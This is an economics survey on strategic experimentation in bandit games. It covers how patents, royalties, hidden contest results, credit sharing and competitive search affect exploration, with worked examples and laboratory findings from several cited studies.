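An exclusive right to a good arm makes strict rivals explore as readily as a lone player, because the other player can no longer copy the discovery. Brânzei and Peres end their paper by asking about two other kinds of protection, and they leave both questions open. Under the first, once Alice explores, Bob may not pull the risky arm for the next k rounds. Under the second, he may pull it, but he owes her a fixed fraction of every reward he earns there during those rounds. The calculations below for the zero-sum game are this report's own.

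### Barring the copier

In the earlier three-round game, with a uniform prior, no discounting and p between 1/2 and 2/3, strict rivals without protection explore when p is below 9/16 (0.563). A lone player explores when p is below 13/22 (0.591).

A one-round ban changes nothing, because Bob stays safe in round two anyway and copies in round three. The ban has to cover both later rounds. Under a two-round ban, Bob earns 3p and Alice earns 13/12 + 7p/6, the same as a lone player. Her lead is 13/12 − 11p/6, which is positive exactly when p is below 13/22. Since Bob earns what she would have earned by staying safe, she faces the same choice as a lone player.

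When a lone explorer would finish ahead, the ban leads both players to explore in round one. It applies only to a player who has not yet explored, so it then bars neither of them. At p = 0.575, each expects about 1.756, compared with 1.725 if both stay safe.

In a long game the ban has to last much longer. Suppose the players are very patient, and Bob plays safe while the ban lasts and then copies Alice one round late. Under a uniform prior, a player who knows which arm is better earns (1 + p²)/2 per round on average, which beats the safe arm by (1 − p)²/2. Alice has that advantage to herself for at most k rounds, so

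lead ≤ 1/2 − p + k(1 − p)²/2

This is negative when p is above √(1 + k)/(1 + √(1 + k)). The bound is 0.586 for k = 1, the same as without a ban, and rises to 0.667 for three rounds, 0.75 for eight and 0.909 for 99. An equally patient lone player would explore at almost any p below 1. Only a permanent ban fully restores the lone player's threshold, and it does so at every discount factor.

### Charging the copier

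Now suppose Bob may copy but pays Alice a fraction φ of his reward. In the three-round game he copies when she repeats the risky arm, which happens half the time if she repeats only a success, and he then expects to earn 2/3. Every payment counts twice, because it lowers his total and raises hers by the same amount. Her lead becomes

lead = 3/4 − 4p/3 + 2φ/3

At p = 13/22, this is zero when φ = 5/88, so a royalty of about 5.7% does as much as a complete ban.

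This assumes that Alice doesn't bluff by pulling the risky arm again after a failure, but a royalty gives her a reason to. Against a rival who always copies, the bluff only breaks even without a royalty, whereas the fee on Bob's mistaken pull makes it gain her 2φ/3 on average. If Bob copies blindly, he would therefore lose more than the formula suggests.

But Bob can stay safe throughout instead of copying. Alice then collects no royalties, a bluff only costs her money, and her lead is at most 13/12 − 11p/6, however high the royalty. That rules out exploration when p is above 13/22. When p is below 13/22 and the royalty is at least 5/88, she finishes ahead by playing openly, whether Bob copies, stays safe or explores for himself in round two. The threshold is therefore exactly 13/22 for any royalty of at least 5/88. A lower royalty has a partial effect. At 3%, for example, the rivals explore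 at least up to p = 0.5775.

In long games, even a tiny royalty is enough to restore exploration if it never expires. Suppose Alice has found that the risky arm pays 0.8, the safe arm pays 0.7 and the royalty is 1%. Bob falls behind by 0.1 per round if he stays safe and by 0.016 if he follows her. Her lead keeps growing either way, while what she lost by testing becomes small relative to the length of the game. Rivals who are patient enough will therefore explore at any p below M\*, which no ban of fixed length can achieve.

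### Do stronger patents bring a breakthrough sooner?

A patent on a breakthrough can also change how firms search for it. In Das and Klein's two-firm race, the established method has a known success rate, and the new one may be faster or may not work at all. Each firm sees the other's choices, and the amount of research is fixed. The breakthrough is worth 1, of which the winner gets V and the loser gets ℓ = 1 − V. V = 1/2 means no patent protection, and V = 1 means the winner takes everything.

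Equally able firms make the same choices a cartel would, whatever the patent strength. If one firm is better at using the new method and V is above 1/2, the weaker firm keeps using that method longer than a cartel would want.

Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the established method succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year. The new method, if it works, succeeds at 0.8 per year for the stronger firm and 0.5 for the weaker one. The stronger firm always returns to the established method when its belief in the new one falls to 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. For the weaker firm, the two methods are equally likely to succeed immediately at a belief of 0.4, but a cartel would move that firm back much earlier, when the belief falls to 0.629. If the new method works, the stronger firm will probably succeed soon anyway, so the weaker firm is more useful on the established method in case the new one doesn't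 work.

A self-interested weaker firm also cares about who wins. Its failures with the new method make both firms more pessimistic about it, so the stronger firm gives up on it sooner. When the loser gets little, this benefits the weaker firm, so it keeps trying the new method.

The table applies Das and Klein's formulas to this example. The last column starts from a belief of 0.7.

| Winner's share, V | Weaker firm leaves the new method at | Average years to a breakthrough |
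|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no protection) | 0.629 | 1.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 1.87 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.346 | 1.88 |

The table shows that the expected wait gets longer as patent protection rises from none to full, although only by about three weeks. Das and Klein conclude instead that the wait is shortest at an intermediate patent strength, which is V = 0.6 here. At that strength, the weaker firm always uses the method with the higher immediate chance of success. They treat this as the way to minimise the wait, but it makes the weaker firm spend too long duplicating the stronger firm's work and leaves the case where the new method fails uncovered.

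Their finding about duplication still holds after this correction. They offer duplication as one reason pharmaceutical research became less productive between 1990 and 2010, a period in which the TRIPS agreement obliged World Trade Organization members to protect drug patents. But their model fixes the amount of research, so it leaves out the main argument for patents, that firms would spend less on research without them.

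### Protecting the first discovery in the laboratory

That argument is harder to settle when one discovery leads to others. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) compares a rule that reserves follow-up discoveries for the first finder with one that opens them to everyone.

In this model, each player puts effort into original research and into exploiting its results. Let A be the reward for a unit of original research and B the reward for a follow-up. Each kind of effort has a rising marginal cost. A protected player keeps every follow-up but bears the cost of the work, so they do research until its marginal cost reaches (A + B)/2. Without protection, n players share the follow-ups and put a lot of effort into competing for them, so they do research only until its marginal cost reaches A + B/n². In the experiment, A is 16, B is about 26.6 and there are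 four players, so research stops at a marginal cost of about 21 with protection and 17.6 without. The theory therefore predicts about 20% more original research with protection, and less follow-up work because protected players don't have to hurry.

To test this, they ran a treasure hunt with 154 students in 2019. Groups of four searched a shared board of 2,100 hexagons, about 5% of which hid a treasure. The treasures lay in triangles of three adjacent hexagons. The first treasure found in a triangle paid 320. The other two paid only 80 each but were easier to find, because a search next to a known treasure had at least a one-in-three chance of success. In every round, each player drew a search cost between 5 and 35, then either searched one hexagon or skipped the round. Players saw each other's successes but not each other's failures. With protection, only the finder of a first treasure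 could search the hexagons around it.

Each group played four games of 50 rounds. Of the 154 students, 34 played alone instead of in a group.

| | Protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for first treasures, share of turns | 60% | 53% |
| Searches for follow-up treasures, share of turns | 78% | 90% |
| Median cost limit, first treasures | 22 | 19 |
| Median cost limit, follow-up treasures | 26 | 29 |
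| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

As the theory predicts, protection made players less likely to search for the remaining treasures, by 10 percentage points overall and by 17 when the search cost was above 15. Some of this caution makes sense, since a protected finder can wait for a round with a low search cost.

Surprisingly, protection had no statistically significant effect on the search for first treasures, although it raised the value of a find. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to what psychologists call underweighting of rare events, in which people who learn odds from experience respond more to how often a choice pays than to how much. First treasures are rare, and protection raises their value but not their frequency. Two other results fit this explanation. Solo players searched about as often when the first treasure paid 260 as when it paid 320. Protected players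 accepted higher costs when searching for the more frequent follow-ups than for first treasures, although the theory predicts the same cost limit for both.

The evidence that protection doesn't encourage original research is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect is an increase of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 5, which is consistent both with no effect and with the rise of about 11 points that the theory implies.

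Protection did make the search more efficient. Without it, players dug in the same place at the same time or crowded around one known triangle, where only two treasures remained. Lampert and colleagues suggest keeping this benefit without the monopoly, for example through a market where firms sell information about failed research.

Protected players also searched 2 percentage points more for first treasures just after someone else had found one, though they could not profit from that find. Lampert and colleagues infer that keeping discoveries secret could discourage other searchers.

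### When it pays to hide a success

A contest organiser can decide both who gets the prize and what contestants learn about each other. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) asks which design gives the best chance of achieving an innovation that may be impossible. In the model, the organiser has a fixed prize and gains nothing from a second success.

A contest can announce a success immediately and give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. Halac and colleagues show that either sharing the prize or hiding successes makes this contest worse, but doing both can make it better. Sharing reduces the reward for success, and hiding successes makes contestants fear that someone has already won.

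A two-period example shows why. Two contestants each think the innovation is feasible with probability 0.5. If it is, a contestant who works for a period succeeds with probability 0.5. Work costs 1 per period, and both contestants work in the first period. The table shows how large the prize must be for a contestant who failed in the first period to work again in the second, if no success has been announced.

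| | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes the whole prize | 13.3 | 16 |
| All who succeed share equally | 13.3 | 9.6 |

Suppose the prize is 10 and results are public. After both contestants fail, each puts the chance that the innovation is feasible at 0.2. Another try is then worth 0.75 on average, less than its cost of 1, so both stop.

Suppose results are hidden, the prize is shared, and a contestant's first try has failed. With probability 5/6 the rival has failed too, and trying again is worth 0.75. With probability 1/6 the rival has succeeded, so the innovation is feasible and another try has a one-half chance of winning half the prize, which is worth 2.5. The expected value of trying again is 1.04, so both contestants do. This raises the chance of an innovation from 37.5% to 46.9%. If the first success took the whole prize, trying again after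 the rival had succeeded would be worth nothing, and the expected value would be only 0.63.

Hiding results keeps contestants hopeful when everybody has failed, which is the only time the organiser needs them to continue. However, they also keep working needlessly for a while after a hidden success.

In their main model, time is continuous and a feasible innovation arrives at rate α for each contestant, who pays c per unit of time. With two contestants, the hidden, shared contest is better exactly when αV/2 is greater than c. This means that a contestant who knew that the rival had succeeded would still work for half the prize. With α = 0.5, a prize of 10 and a starting belief of 0.9, the dividing line is a cost of 2.5:

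| Cost per year of work | Public, winner takes all | Hidden, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 69.4% |

With N contestants, the hidden contest is better if αV/N is at least c, and the public one is better if αV/2 is below c. Between those limits, the best design may announce successes until a set date and hide them afterwards. These results assume that the organiser reveals either everything or nothing at any given time. Halac and colleagues show that other schemes, such as announcing only when more than a certain number have succeeded, can sometimes do better, but they don't identify the best design overall.

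Secrecy also depends on the contestants, since a winner might announce a success to scare off the others. When αV/N is at least c, winners keep quiet because an announcement would prove that success is possible and so encourage the others. In other cases a winner may gain by announcing.

If the prize equals the innovation's full value, a public winner-takes-all contest is best for an organiser who also counts the contestants' costs. When the budget is far smaller than that value, as it may be for a medical discovery, the hidden contest can still be better, even after counting the work it wastes.

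### How much should the loser get?

The division of credit that maximizes researchers' joint payoff after costs gives the loser something between nothing and an equal share. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, proves that the only equilibrium is efficient if a breakthrough leaves the loser neither better nor worse off, and that otherwise no efficient equilibrium exists. Researchers continue too long if losing would leave them worse off, because they fear being beaten, and they leave the work to each other if losing would leave them better off.

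Suppose two researchers each earn 1 per year from other work, which is worth 10 at an interest rate of 10%. A breakthrough ends that work and is worth 50 in total. If the project is feasible, a researcher who works on it succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year. The pair should stop when their belief that the project is feasible falls to 0.167. The next table shows when one researcher would stop if the other had already stopped.

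| Winner gets | Loser gets | Researcher stops at a belief of |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.333 |

The loser's payoff of 10 exactly replaces the income that the breakthrough ended. Wu's condition doesn't depend on the winner's reward. A larger reward makes each researcher work longer, but it also makes longer work worthwhile for the pair.

The contract requires knowing who made the breakthrough, but not observing effort. If nobody can establish who made it, the researchers can divide the credit according to how much each was working when it happened. Neither contract is enough if one researcher is more productive, because efficiency then requires them to stop at different beliefs.

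## What if the rivals can search in many places?

In the contests so far, the rivals mostly decide how long to work on one uncertain project. Rivals often must also choose where to search, as a drug company does when it chooses among thousands of compounds. Little is known about the zero-sum bandit with several risky arms, but economists have solved some simpler games in which rivals can search in different places.

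### One prize, many places

Liu and Wong (2023), in *Strategic Exploration*, study two players who search many alternatives for the one good one. Neither sees where the other is looking, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Each player has to balance prioritisation, which means trying the most promising places first, against pre-emption, which means trying a place before the rival gets there. Pre-emption gives a player reason to search early the places the rival will visit soon, and to put off those the rival will leave until last.

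If Alice could predict the order in which Bob searches, she could check each place just before he did and win almost every time. Both players therefore have to randomise.

Suppose a prize lies at one of 100 sites, 50 in the north and 50 in the south. There is a 75% chance that it is in the north, so each northern site holds the prize with probability 1.5% and each southern site with probability 0.5%. Each company can check one site per day. A company searching alone would finish the north before starting on the south.

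Two rivals search differently. To Alice, a site she hasn't checked is worth its chance of holding the prize multiplied by the chance that Bob hasn't checked it yet. If both companies check northern sites in random order, each has covered two thirds of the north after 33 days. An unchecked northern site is then worth 1.5% × 1/3 = 0.5%, the same as a southern one. From then on, each company spends a quarter of its time on the remaining northern sites and three quarters on the southern ones. This split makes the value of every unchecked site fall at the same rate, so neither company gains by changing where or when it looks.

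If Bob searched all of the north first, still in random order, Alice could win 53% of the time by searching the north for 37.5 days, then the south, and then her remaining northern sites. When she moved to the south, Bob would still have 12.5 northern sites to check.

Liu and Wong prove that this way of searching, which they call the levelling strategy, is the only Nash equilibrium when each player has enough time to check everything. The players search the same growing set of places from start to finish, and they start searching less promising places before they have finished the better ones. In the example, if nobody has found the prize after 33 days, the companies have spent a third of their combined work checking sites that the other company had also checked.

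The next table applies Liu and Wong's formulas to the example and to a version in which all sites are equally likely.

| Average days until somebody finds the prize | North has 75% | All sites equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| one company alone | 37.5 | 50 |
| two rivals | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| two companies with one owner | 18.8 | 25 |

When all sites are equally likely, the companies would lose nothing by agreeing that one takes the north and the other the south. But each would then want to check some of the other's sites early and save its own for later, so the agreement would break down. Rivals take 33% longer than a joint owner when all sites are equally likely, and 48% longer when the north is more promising.

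The equilibrium also stays the same if the winner gets only the larger share of the prize, or if the prize grows over time, as when a new technology becomes safer with age. Both players would prefer to wait for a growing prize. But a player who searches early and finds nothing knows which places to skip later, and this advantage outweighs the benefit of waiting. Liu and Wong conclude that competition can push players into using unreliable technologies too early. With more than two players, there are also equilibria in which groups divide the places between them and compete only within each group.

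In the earlier *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures* (Fershtman and Rubinstein, 1997), two players look for a prize in labelled boxes and choose how many costly search units to employ. In equilibrium they employ equal numbers of units and open the boxes in a completely random order, which is inefficient. Liu and Wong point out that this version is very hard to solve unless all the boxes are equally likely to hold the prize, so they treat the places as a continuum. The figures for 100 sites are therefore approximations.

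These results depend on the players searching in secret. In *Search for a moving target in a competitive environment* (2020), players take turns looking for a moving object and see where the others have looked. The equilibria are then exactly the strategies in which each player always searches a place where the object is most likely to be.

Suppose each company has time to check only one region, both choose at once, and they share the prize if they choose the same region. If the prize has a 75% chance of being in the north and a 25% chance of being in the south, half of the north is worth more than all of the south, so both companies go north and miss the prize a quarter of the time. If the chances are 60% and 40%, a company whose rival searches the north expects 40% of the prize from searching the south alone and 30% from sharing the north, so the companies split up. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber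 (2020), in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information*, prove a general version for players with private hints about where the prize is. An equilibrium with the best total payoff exists if each player ranks the places as society would, and would rather search any plausible place alone than share another or not search at all.

### A short deadline

A deadline that leaves no time to check everything can help rivals divide the work. Suppose the search in the 75% example must end after 80 days. The companies can compete as before until day 60, when each has 40 unchecked sites, all equally valuable to it. They can then divide the map into two halves, each containing 20 of Alice's unchecked sites and 20 of Bob's. Each company has exactly enough sites in its own half to last until the deadline, so it gains nothing by visiting the other's half. With more time, a company would run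 out of sites there and would want to search the other's half first.

With this division, the companies are certain to find the prize by day 80. If they compete until the end, which is also an equilibrium, the chance is 97%. Nothing in the model makes them choose the better outcome.

The companies can divide the map only once the remaining sites are equally valuable and numerous enough. With a deadline of 50 days, they can do this from day 33, which raises the chance of finding the prize only from 81% to 83%. If all sites were equally likely to hold the prize, they could divide the map on the first day and be certain to find it by day 50, compared with a 75% chance if they competed throughout.

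### A weaker searcher

Now suppose Alice can check one site per day and Bob only one every two days. Bob spreads his effort over the same sites as Alice, at half the intensity. When she has checked every site, after 100 days, he has checked each with probability one half. He could use those 100 days to check every site in the north instead, but if he concentrated on fewer sites, Alice could go to those first.

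Alice wins 75% of the time and Bob 25%, so twice the speed gives her three times the chance of winning. If two independent companies, each as fast as Bob, replaced her, each of the three would win a third of the time. Alice wins more often than the pair's combined two thirds because she never checks the same site twice, while the two companies may duplicate each other's searches.

This also means that losing staff to the stronger side hurts the weaker side's chance of winning. Suppose the weaker of two countries has a third of the researchers, and so a 25% chance of winning. If a quarter of its researchers move to the other country, its chance falls to about 17%.

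Even if Bob could check almost nothing, he would slow Alice's search. She would have to randomise to stop him from beating her to the sites she planned to leave until later, and would need 41.7 days on average to find the prize, compared with 37.5 with no rival.

### When one player's failure is good news for the other

In these hunts the players can search the same places. In *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, Klein and Rady (2010) instead give each player a safe arm and their own risky arm, and assume that exactly one of the two risky arms is good. For example, one drug company may believe that a virus causes a disease while another believes that a bacterium does. Every result is public, and neither player's success reduces the other's income, so the players affect each other only through what they learn.

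If Alice explores alone without success, she becomes less hopeful and Bob becomes more hopeful. If both explore without success, neither changes their mind, because their failures cancel out. Bob's success proves that Alice's arm is bad.

While Bob is exploring, Alice's own exploration gives her no information she can use. If her arm is good, she is already on it when it succeeds. If it is bad, it will never succeed, and she learns this from Bob's success. She should therefore join him only if her arm's expected income is at least as high as the safe arm's. While Bob stays on the safe arm, she is in the same position as a lone player, who accepts some loss of income for the chance of a discovery.

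Suppose, as in the earlier drilling example, that the safe arm pays 1 per year, the interest rate is 10% and a good risky arm succeeds once every five years on average. The table follows from Klein and Rady's formulas. A player's belief is the probability they assign to their own arm being the good one.

| A good risky arm pays, per year | Self-interested players | A joint owner would use both risky arms when Alice's belief is between |
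|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (low stakes) | each explores only above a belief of 0.625 | never |
| 1.6 (intermediate stakes) | in the symmetric case, the more hopeful player explores, and both do at 0.5 | 0.441 and 0.559 |
| 3 (high stakes) | each explores at a belief of 0.333 or more | 0.273 and 0.727 |

With low stakes and beliefs near one half, nobody explores, even though one of the arms is certain to be good. A joint owner would make the same choice, because using both arms would earn an average of only 0.93 per player per year. Nobody free-rides either. Alice stops exploring when her belief falls to 0.625, so Bob's belief never rises enough for him to start.

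Some free-riding remains when the stakes are high. If Alice's belief is 0.3, a joint owner would have both players explore at once, and finding the answer would take five years on average. In equilibrium, Alice waits for about nine months while Bob's failures raise her belief to one third. She then joins him, and the average delay is under three months.

When all players share the same risky arm, as in the earlier drilling example, free-riding makes them more likely to give up on a good one. With opposite arms, the players cannot both be pessimistic about their own arms. At intermediate or high stakes, at least one is always willing to explore, so they eventually learn the truth with certainty, as they would under a joint owner. Klein and Rady also show that there is always an equilibrium with an expected delay of less than a third of the time a joint owner would need.

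An adversarial arrangement, such as a trial with two opposing sides, may therefore suit a society that cares strongly about finding the truth. The players are certain to learn the truth only if one side is right. If both arms may be bad, both players can become pessimistic and stop exploring. But there is still an equilibrium in which they learn the truth as often as they would if one owner controlled both arms.

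Players may choose opposite arms voluntarily. Klein and Rady show that if each player can pick one of the two hypotheses at the start, they pick different ones when the hypotheses are about equally likely and the stakes are high enough.

### When players must split what they find

So far, two players who use the same good arm have each received its full reward. If they must split it, they have another reason to choose different arms.

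*Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that once everyone knows what the arms are worth, the number of players on each arm in equilibrium is roughly proportional to that arm's reward. Suppose three arms pay 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and there are three players. Two split the best arm's reward and one takes the second arm, for a total of 1.4. If one of the two moved to the third arm, the total would rise to 1.6, but that player's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

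*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) adds travel between sites and rewards that the players must discover. Two foraging animals start at one end of a line of sites, where they know of a reward of 1 per time step. A larger reward, unknown to both, lies at the other end, and the sites in between are empty. At each step, an animal moves to a random neighbouring site with a fixed probability, called its exploration rate. Otherwise, it heads for, or stays at, the best reward it has seen so far. When both animals are at the same site, they split its reward.

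Each animal's exploration rate is its strategy in the game. A rate of zero means it never leaves the known reward. A high rate helps it find the far reward but also makes it wander off afterwards. A lone animal therefore does best by exploring at an intermediate rate if the far reward is above some threshold, which rises with distance, and by staying put otherwise.

The Nash equilibria take three forms:

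- **Both stay** when the far reward is at most half the lone animal's threshold. An animal whose rival stays gets only half of the near reward, so the far reward looks twice as attractive as it would to a lone animal.
- **One explores and the other stays** when the far reward is somewhat larger or closer.
- **Both explore** when it is larger or closer still.

Suppose the far reward is 2.1, it lies four steps away, and the animals' horizon is about 5,000 steps. The table shows the two animals' combined payoff.

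| Outcome | Exploration rates | Combined payoff | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 | no |
| both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 | yes |
| one explores, one stays | 0.30 and 0 | 11,082 | yes |

When one animal stays and the other explores, somebody collects the near reward at every step, for a total of 5,000. The explorer adds 6,082 from the far site, which it never has to share. If both explore, the near reward often goes uncollected, and they split the far reward whenever they meet there. Even so, when Wolfe and Plotkin let the animals adjust their rates in small steps, 83% of starting points led to both exploring. Animals that adjust this way can also get stuck with both staying, because exploring slightly more reduces the food they collect and almost never leads to the far site.

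In this example the explorer gets at least 6,082 and the animal that stays gets at most 5,000. Unlike the first explorer in the zero-sum bandit, this one finishes well ahead, because its rival doesn't follow. Strict rivals would not accept this division, since the one that stayed could match the explorer's rate and finish level on average.

When both animals stay, their combined payoff is always lower than when one explores alone. When both explore, it is lower than with one explorer if the extra food the second explorer brings from the far site is worth less than the near reward they leave uncollected. Wolfe and Plotkin looked for cases in which a Nash equilibrium has a lower combined payoff than another outcome that is stable under small adjustments. They found this in 48% of the combinations of distance and reward they tried with a horizon of 1,000 steps, and in 14% with a horizon of a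 million steps. A food patch that may run out at any moment has the same effect as a shorter horizon.

In most of these cases, one animal would lose by moving to the better outcome. If both explore, for example, one of them would have to give up the far reward entirely. Both animals would gain in fewer than 1% of the combinations, including the one in the table.

### A signal of discovery

Wolfe and Plotkin then let an animal signal when it reaches the far reward, and let the other change its exploration rate in response. In the example's only remaining Nash equilibrium, both animals explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the far reward, after which the other stays at the near one. Their combined payoff is 11,362, 21% more than when both explore without a signal and slightly more than any pair of fixed rates can achieve.

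The signal works because the discovery makes exploring less attractive to the other animal, which would have to share the far reward but can now have the near one to itself. In the zero-sum bandit, by contrast, Bob switches to a good arm when he learns that Alice has found it, because he would get its full reward.

A signal cannot help when both animals stay, because neither finds anything to report. When both explore and both would gain from the better outcome, a signal removed the problem in all 6 cases at a horizon of 5,000 steps, but in only 5 of 11 at 100,000. When one animal would lose from the change, a signal removed the problem in 8% to 29% of cases, depending on the horizon.

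These figures depend on the rule that an animal without a signal keeps the same exploration rate for life, so it continues to wander even after finding the better food. An animal that could stay at the better food once it found it would lose less by exploring, which could change when exploring is worthwhile for one or both animals. A simpler version with only two sites has the same kinds of stable outcome, so the conflict does not seem to depend on the line of empty sites.

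## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

The models assume that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, plan several moves ahead and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this theory in laboratory experiments where volunteers play simplified versions of the games for real money.

### Leaving the test to someone else

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, tested whether people leave exploration to a partner who gives up less by exploring. Each of 52 players played 20 two-round games. In each round, a player chose between a fixed payment and three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls. Each red ball drawn paid $5, and three draws were worth $7.50 on average before anyone had seen a result. The fixed payment was $4, $8 or $12, and at least one player in every pair had the $8 payment. Both partners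 saw every draw and knew each other's fixed payment.

An $8 player gives up 50 cents on average by exploring in round one. The information is worth more than that if nobody else will explore, so an $8 player should explore when paired with a $12 player. A $4 player should explore in any case, so an $8 player paired with one should take the fixed payment and watch. The last column of the table follows from these payoffs.

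| Player's fixed payment | Partner's | Prediction for round one | Players who explored | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | explore | 95% | $3.75 |
| $8 | $4 | stay safe | 22% | $0.36 |
| $8 | $12 | explore | 47% | $0.75 |
| $12 | $8 | stay safe | 2% | $4.34 |

The $8 players explored more than twice as often when their partner was unlikely to explore for them, so they took the partner into account. But more than half of them failed to explore when they should have, and that mistake costs twice as much as exploring unnecessarily. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), also reports a bias towards exploring too little.

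When only one partner explored in round one, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence for strategic thinking than it seems, because the predicted explorer always had the smaller fixed payment. If partners chose independently at the rates in the table, the figure would be about 98%. The gap between 22% and 47% is better evidence of strategic thinking.

Players who explored in round one were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the urn in round two, after allowing for what the draws had shown. Boyce and colleagues suggest that this is because people resist evidence against their earlier choices. But players did not know how the experimenters had chosen the share of red balls, so those who explored may have been more optimistic from the start.

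### Free-riding and taking turns

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, avoided this problem by telling players the odds. Their 100 participants in Sydney played a version of the drilling game of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points per second. The risky arm was good with probability 0.5. A good arm paid 2,500 points every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. Players saw each other's choices and payoffs. Games ended at random, after two minutes on average.

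In some groups, the members' risky arms were either all good or all bad, so one member's success proved that the others' arms were good too. In the control groups, each member's arm was good or bad independently, so members could learn nothing about their own arms from the others' results.

A lone player should explore until the belief that the arm is good falls to 0.233. Hörner, Klein and Rady found that in the best equilibrium for groups whose arms are all of the same quality, everyone also explores down to 0.233. If players' choices depend only on their shared belief, as Keller and colleagues assume, they free-ride at beliefs somewhat above 0.233 and take turns exploring.

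| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, control | Threes, shared quality | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring at beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Choices that fit a single cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time when exactly one member explored | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Players whose arms had the same quality explored less, switched arms more often and often left one member to explore alone. This behavior is much closer to taking turns than to the best equilibrium. They also earned more than the control groups, so they used what the others found. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, as the theory predicts for this kind of arm.

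Players also free-rode where the theory predicts they would not. In pairs with a shared arm quality, they explored 68% of the time at beliefs so optimistic that exploring is the best choice whatever the partner does, compared with 90% in the control pairs. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to free-ride but misjudged when to start. In pairs, the gap between the two treatments was significantly larger at the beliefs where free-riding makes sense, which supports this explanation. In groups of three, the gap was not significantly larger at those beliefs.

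Many players also kept exploring far too long. No player should explore once the belief falls below 0.233, but in the games that reached that point, control groups explored 66% to 76% of the time and groups with a shared arm quality explored 33% to 51% of the time. Players in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues explored too little, so people do not consistently err in one direction.

### Choosing before the rival does

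*Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) reports a psychology experiment in which 180 students in Basel chose between two urns that held both gains and losses. 36 students played alone and 144 played in pairs. They could draw free samples from either urn before deciding, and they earned money according to the average value of the urn they ended up with. In a pair, the first player to stop sampling chose an urn, and the rival got the other one. Each player saw which urn the rival sampled but not what came out of it.

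The experiment tests whether the fear of being second cuts a search short, as it does in the pre-emption races. The median number of draws fell from 18 when people searched alone to one when they competed. Some of this fall is automatic, because the faster player ends the search for both. Phillips and colleagues paired up the search lengths of the solo players and found that the median would have been 11 if competition had not changed anyone's behaviour.

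Solo players got the better urn in 71% of tasks. In pairs, the player who chose first got it in 58% and the other in 42%. Searching less therefore led to worse choices, but waiting would have been riskier. In simulations where the rival stops after eight draws, a player has an 83% chance of getting the better urn by stopping after seven draws, 80% by stopping after five, and 16% by waiting for nine. If each player tries to stop one draw before the other, both end up taking a single draw.

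The players' combined payoff doesn't depend on how long they search, because one always gets the better urn and the other the worse one. The contest is therefore as strictly competitive as the zero-sum bandit, and rivalry reduces exploration in both games, though for different reasons. In the urn contest, players aren't charged for samples and can't copy each other, but a player who takes one sample too many loses the choice of urn.

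The students did not behave quite like the simulated players. After a first draw showed a gain, half stopped drawing immediately. After a loss, only 21% did, although in the simulation a player who sees a loss does well to take the other urn at once. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is because people dislike options with unknown odds. Players also did not search less in the next task after an opponent had chosen first.

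Phillips (2014), whose dissertation *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks* includes this study, warns that such short searches will probably miss the occasional large loss from an option that usually pays well. The dissertation also describes simulated players whose strategies evolve over many generations. Under the strongest competition, they chose after one draw and did little better than chance.

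### Hidden successes and shared prizes

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the finding of Halac and colleagues that a contest can produce more innovation if the organiser hides successes and shares the prize. Fifty-six participants at the University of Alaska Anchorage competed in pairs for $40. Each contestant had up to two tries, at $6 each, to draw a green chip from a bag. The bag had a 0.2 probability of holding no green chips, which represented an infeasible innovation.

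Participants made decisions for contests with public or hidden results, a winner-takes-all or shared prize, and one of five chances of success per try, from 5% to 100% if the innovation was feasible. The main question was whether a contestant would try again after failing the first time. The table shows the average value of a second try when no contestant has announced a success, calculated from Deck and Kimbrough's formulas.

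| Chance of success per try, if feasible | Public, winner takes all | Hidden, winner takes all | Hidden, shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.06 | $4.92 | $5.86 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $2.34 | $7.97 |

With a second try costing $6, the theory predicts that the public winner-takes-all contest does best at 25% and the hidden, shared one at 75%. At 75%, contestants were 60 percentage points more likely to try again in the hidden, shared contest, as predicted, but at 25% there was no significant difference. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that the hidden, shared contest encourages the most innovation and may be the best choice in more cases than the theory suggests. However, the result at 25% is weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted difference depends on a gain of 6 cents in one contest and a loss of 14 cents in the other.

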